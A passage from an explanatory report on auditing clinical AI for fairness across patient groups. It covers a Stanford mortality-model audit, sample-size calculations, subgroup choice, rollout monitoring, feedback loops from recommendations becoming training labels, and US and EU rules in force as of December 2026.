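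The figures are much weaker evidence of whether the models predict death accurately. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which the surprise question identified from 12% to 93% of the patients who died within a year. The last column of the table is especially hard to interpret, because a clinician who would not be surprised by a death isn't necessarily expecting one. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk of dying, and their clinician would not be surprised if any of them died. A perfectly calibrated model would predict 30 deaths, and the ratio would be 3.3. In primary care, the auditors also compared one-year predictions with answers about death within two years, which raises the ratio further.

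The comparison between the models is biased in favour of Stanford's own, because clinicians could see its flags when they answered. One of the two cancer specialists who supplied the labels on that ward said he sometimes looked at them. That model was also trained on clinicians' orders, so its flags may match clinicians' answers for reasons that have little to do with who will die.

#### Thirteen hospital stays

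The auditors found no difference in performance between the sexes. But on the cancer ward, the Epic model flagged 2 of the 22 patients with a positive label who were recorded as Hispanic with race "Other", compared with 28 of 105 overall. It flagged none of the 13 men among those 22.

The published 95% confidence interval for the men's sensitivity is 0% to 0%. It was calculated by repeatedly sampling from the observed patients, and because all 13 men were missed, every sample gives a sensitivity of 0%. An exact interval would run from 0% to about 25%. If the 28 correct flags had fallen at random among the 105 patients, there would have been a 1.3% chance of missing all 13 men. This suggests a real difference, but the auditors compared many groups in five data sets, and some results this unlikely will occur by chance. Each record also represents a hospital stay, so the same man may appear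 more than once.

Even with more patients, the auditors could not have used the surprise question to tell whether the gap arose because the model underestimated these men's risk or because clinicians overestimated it. They lean towards the first explanation because clinicians gave positive labels at similar rates across ethnic groups on this ward, but similar rates don't show that clinicians identified the right patients in each group. A year later, the hospital could have compared the model's predictions and the clinicians' answers with actual deaths. An auditor who has to use a stand-in outcome should schedule a later comparison with the real one from the start.

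The audit took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, spread over eight to ten months. Much of the work was getting clinicians to answer, and the team rewarded them with chocolate. Ten clinicians completed a survey after seeing the results, and all said that a model's performance in subgroups would affect their decision to use it. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits. Hospital records often differ from the race or ethnicity patients report, so an audit may place some people in the wrong group.

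### How many patients a comparison needs

Lu and colleagues calculated in advance how many labels they needed, but only to estimate each model's overall calibration. For the cancer ward that number was 19, which is far too few to compare groups.

To compare success rates *p*₀ and *p*₁ in two equally large groups, the auditor needs roughly this many patients in each:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

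The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. If 80% of patients in group 0 and 75% in group 1 do well, then

*n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

If the hospital can follow up only 60% of patients, it would need to start with about 1,820 in each group. A very large comparison group would reduce the number of outcomes the auditor needs from the smaller group, but only to about 590. With 100 patients in each group, she could reliably detect only a gap of about 18 points or larger.

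A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a system is fair. Alu and colleagues treated the smaller gap in their simulated audit as random variation, although they had built a sex bias into the data and their test would usually have missed a real gap of that size.

The auditor should compare the whole confidence interval with the largest acceptable gap. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, and 80% of 500 patients in one group and 78% of 500 in the other do well. The observed gap is 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7. The auditor cannot conclude that the true gap is acceptable, because it could be as large as 7 points.

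### Which groups to compare

If the Stanford auditors had compared only men with women, they would have reported no problem.

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviews which groups researchers compare in 73 studies of fairness in health care AI.

| Characteristic | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Sex | 67% |
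| Race or ethnicity | 64% |
| Age | 36% |
| Insurance | 8% |
| Income | 7% |
| Education | 7% |

Only 14% of the studies used a clinical characteristic, such as another illness, and 5% used a feature of the hospital or its equipment. The search covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so the exact percentages may differ in a broader search. Definitions also vary within a category. Mahamadou and colleagues cite research in which small changes to the definitions of racial groups doubled the measured disparity.

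Researchers held interviews and focus groups with 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools under consideration at Stanford, and asked, among other questions, whether any patients might be more likely to be harmed than others. Participants identified eleven groups at risk, most of them defined by illness or economic circumstances. Six of these groups concerned a tool that warns doctors when a repeat laboratory test is likely to be unnecessary, which is close to what an examination recommender does. The interviews show where people expect harm, but the auditor still has to measure whether it occurs.

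For the wrist patients, similar interviews might lead the auditor to add people who need an interpreter, people with arthritis in the same hand, and those who would lose a day's pay by returning for a scan. But each added group raises the chance of a false positive. If she tests 20 independent comparisons and there are no real gaps, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant. A reasonable compromise is to name four or five main comparisons in advance and label the rest exploratory. If an exploratory result looks serious, as the one for the 13 men does, she can test it on new patients.

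### Before and after the software goes live

The hospital can first run the software silently, producing recommendations for current patients that nobody sees. This shows whether the inputs arrive in time, how often the software has no recommendation for patients in each group, and where it disagrees with clinicians. Experts can review those disagreements while everyone involved still remembers the patients' conditions. Silent running cannot show whether the advice would help, because it does not affect the patients' care.

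If the hospital can't permanently restrict access to some wards, it can stage the introduction so that all wards get access, but at different times and in random order. The auditor then compares wards that have the advice with wards still waiting for it in the same month, so as not to mistake a winter rise in falls on icy pavements for an effect of the software. Such trials are feasible on a large scale, as Gohil and colleagues' trial of antibiotic advice included 59 hospitals.

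Once every ward has access, the hospital should keep tracking outcomes by group. Monthly figures for small groups vary a lot. With 40 patients a month and a true success rate of 80%, the observed rate will often fall anywhere between 68% and 92%. The auditor can pool several months of data, and should decide beforehand how large a gap between groups would make the hospital suspend the software.

Many live checks compare the software with human reviewers instead of with outcomes. In Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization (approval of a treatment before the insurer will pay for it), the software in Texas approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The reviewers thus reversed more than half of the software's refusals. A hospital can likewise record overruled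 recommendations for each patient group with little effort. A high reversal rate in one group would be a warning, but a low one could mean that reviewers share the software's errors or have stopped looking closely.

A pilot in Utah uses physicians' judgement in a similar way. Since October 2026, software from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review decisions after they are made, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

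This is a sensible way to catch dangerous prescriptions early, but the first stage is too small to test fairness. If one patient in ten has dark skin, the first 100 will include about ten. Even if the software chose badly for 10% of dark-skinned patients, there would be a 35% chance that none of those ten got a bad prescription. A physician's approval also shows only that the choice was reasonable. To find out whether the treatment works equally well for everyone, somebody would have to ask the patients a few months later whether their skin had improved.

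### When recommendations become the next labels

After the software goes live, its advice influences clinicians' orders. If developers retrain the software on those orders, or an auditor uses them as labels, they are partly judging it against its own advice.

The earlier example of two groups with 100 patients who all need a scan shows how badly this can go. With a threshold of 0.7, a model that knew only the patients' group recommended scans for everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. Suppose clinicians follow this advice for half of their patients and otherwise order scans as before.

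| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans ordered before the software | 90 | 60 |
| Scans ordered with the software | 95 | 30 |
| Agreement between the software and the earlier orders | 90% | 40% |
| Agreement between the software and the new orders | 95% | 70% |

Half as many patients in group 1 now get a scan, yet an agreement audit would show the software improving in both groups and the gap between them shrinking from 50 points to 25. A model retrained on the new orders would estimate a probability of 0.3 for group 1 and still recommend no scans for that group.

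To prevent this, the hospital should record every recommendation, whether the clinician saw it, and what the clinician then did. It can also withhold the advice at random for perhaps one in ten visits. Orders from those visits are a cleaner source of labels, and the patients' outcomes allow a continuing comparison with unaided care. The protection is incomplete because clinicians may apply habits learned from the software even when they see no advice. Withholding advice also becomes harder to justify once good evidence shows that it helps.

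### What the law requires in December 2026

In the United States, the main duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 rule that implements it, published on govinfo, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify "patient care decision support tools" that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule's definition of these tools also includes flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

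A court struck down parts of the rule that concern gender identity in October 2025, but the rest remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). How strictly the government will enforce it is uncertain. As the compliance date of 1 May 2025 approached, the American College of Radiology noted that the health department had removed several online resources about compliance and undergone a large reorganisation.

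The duty to identify tools does not cover software like the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which did not use race as an input. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but a hospital that searched only for tools that use race would miss it.

Vendors will soon have to disclose less about their predictive tools. Since January 2025, makers of certified record software with such tools have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each one, including its training data, validation, known risks and, according to Alu and colleagues, measures of fairness. In 2024, ONC, the federal office in charge of certification, encouraged clinicians to ask for this information, and suggested in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) that it could help them comply with the nondiscrimination rule. ONC has now removed the requirement in a final rule, *Health Data,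 Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which takes effect on 28 December. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams, and the information is also useful to fairness auditors.

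In the European Union, the Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs outside certification. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Article 13 requires developers to tell users, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups, and Article 26 makes user organisations responsible for monitoring it. The act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until August 2028, so they do not yet bind the maker of an examination recommender.

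None of these rules specifies which outcome an auditor should compare. A vendor could therefore meet a requirement to report fairness by measuring it against past orders, even if its software reproduced decades of undertesting. Hospitals can set a stricter standard in their purchase contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand the 31 pieces of information in those contracts and again with every update. A hospital that plans a fairness audit should also ask which label the vendor used, how many patients in each group had a recorded outcome, and whether the hospital can export every recommendation the software makes.
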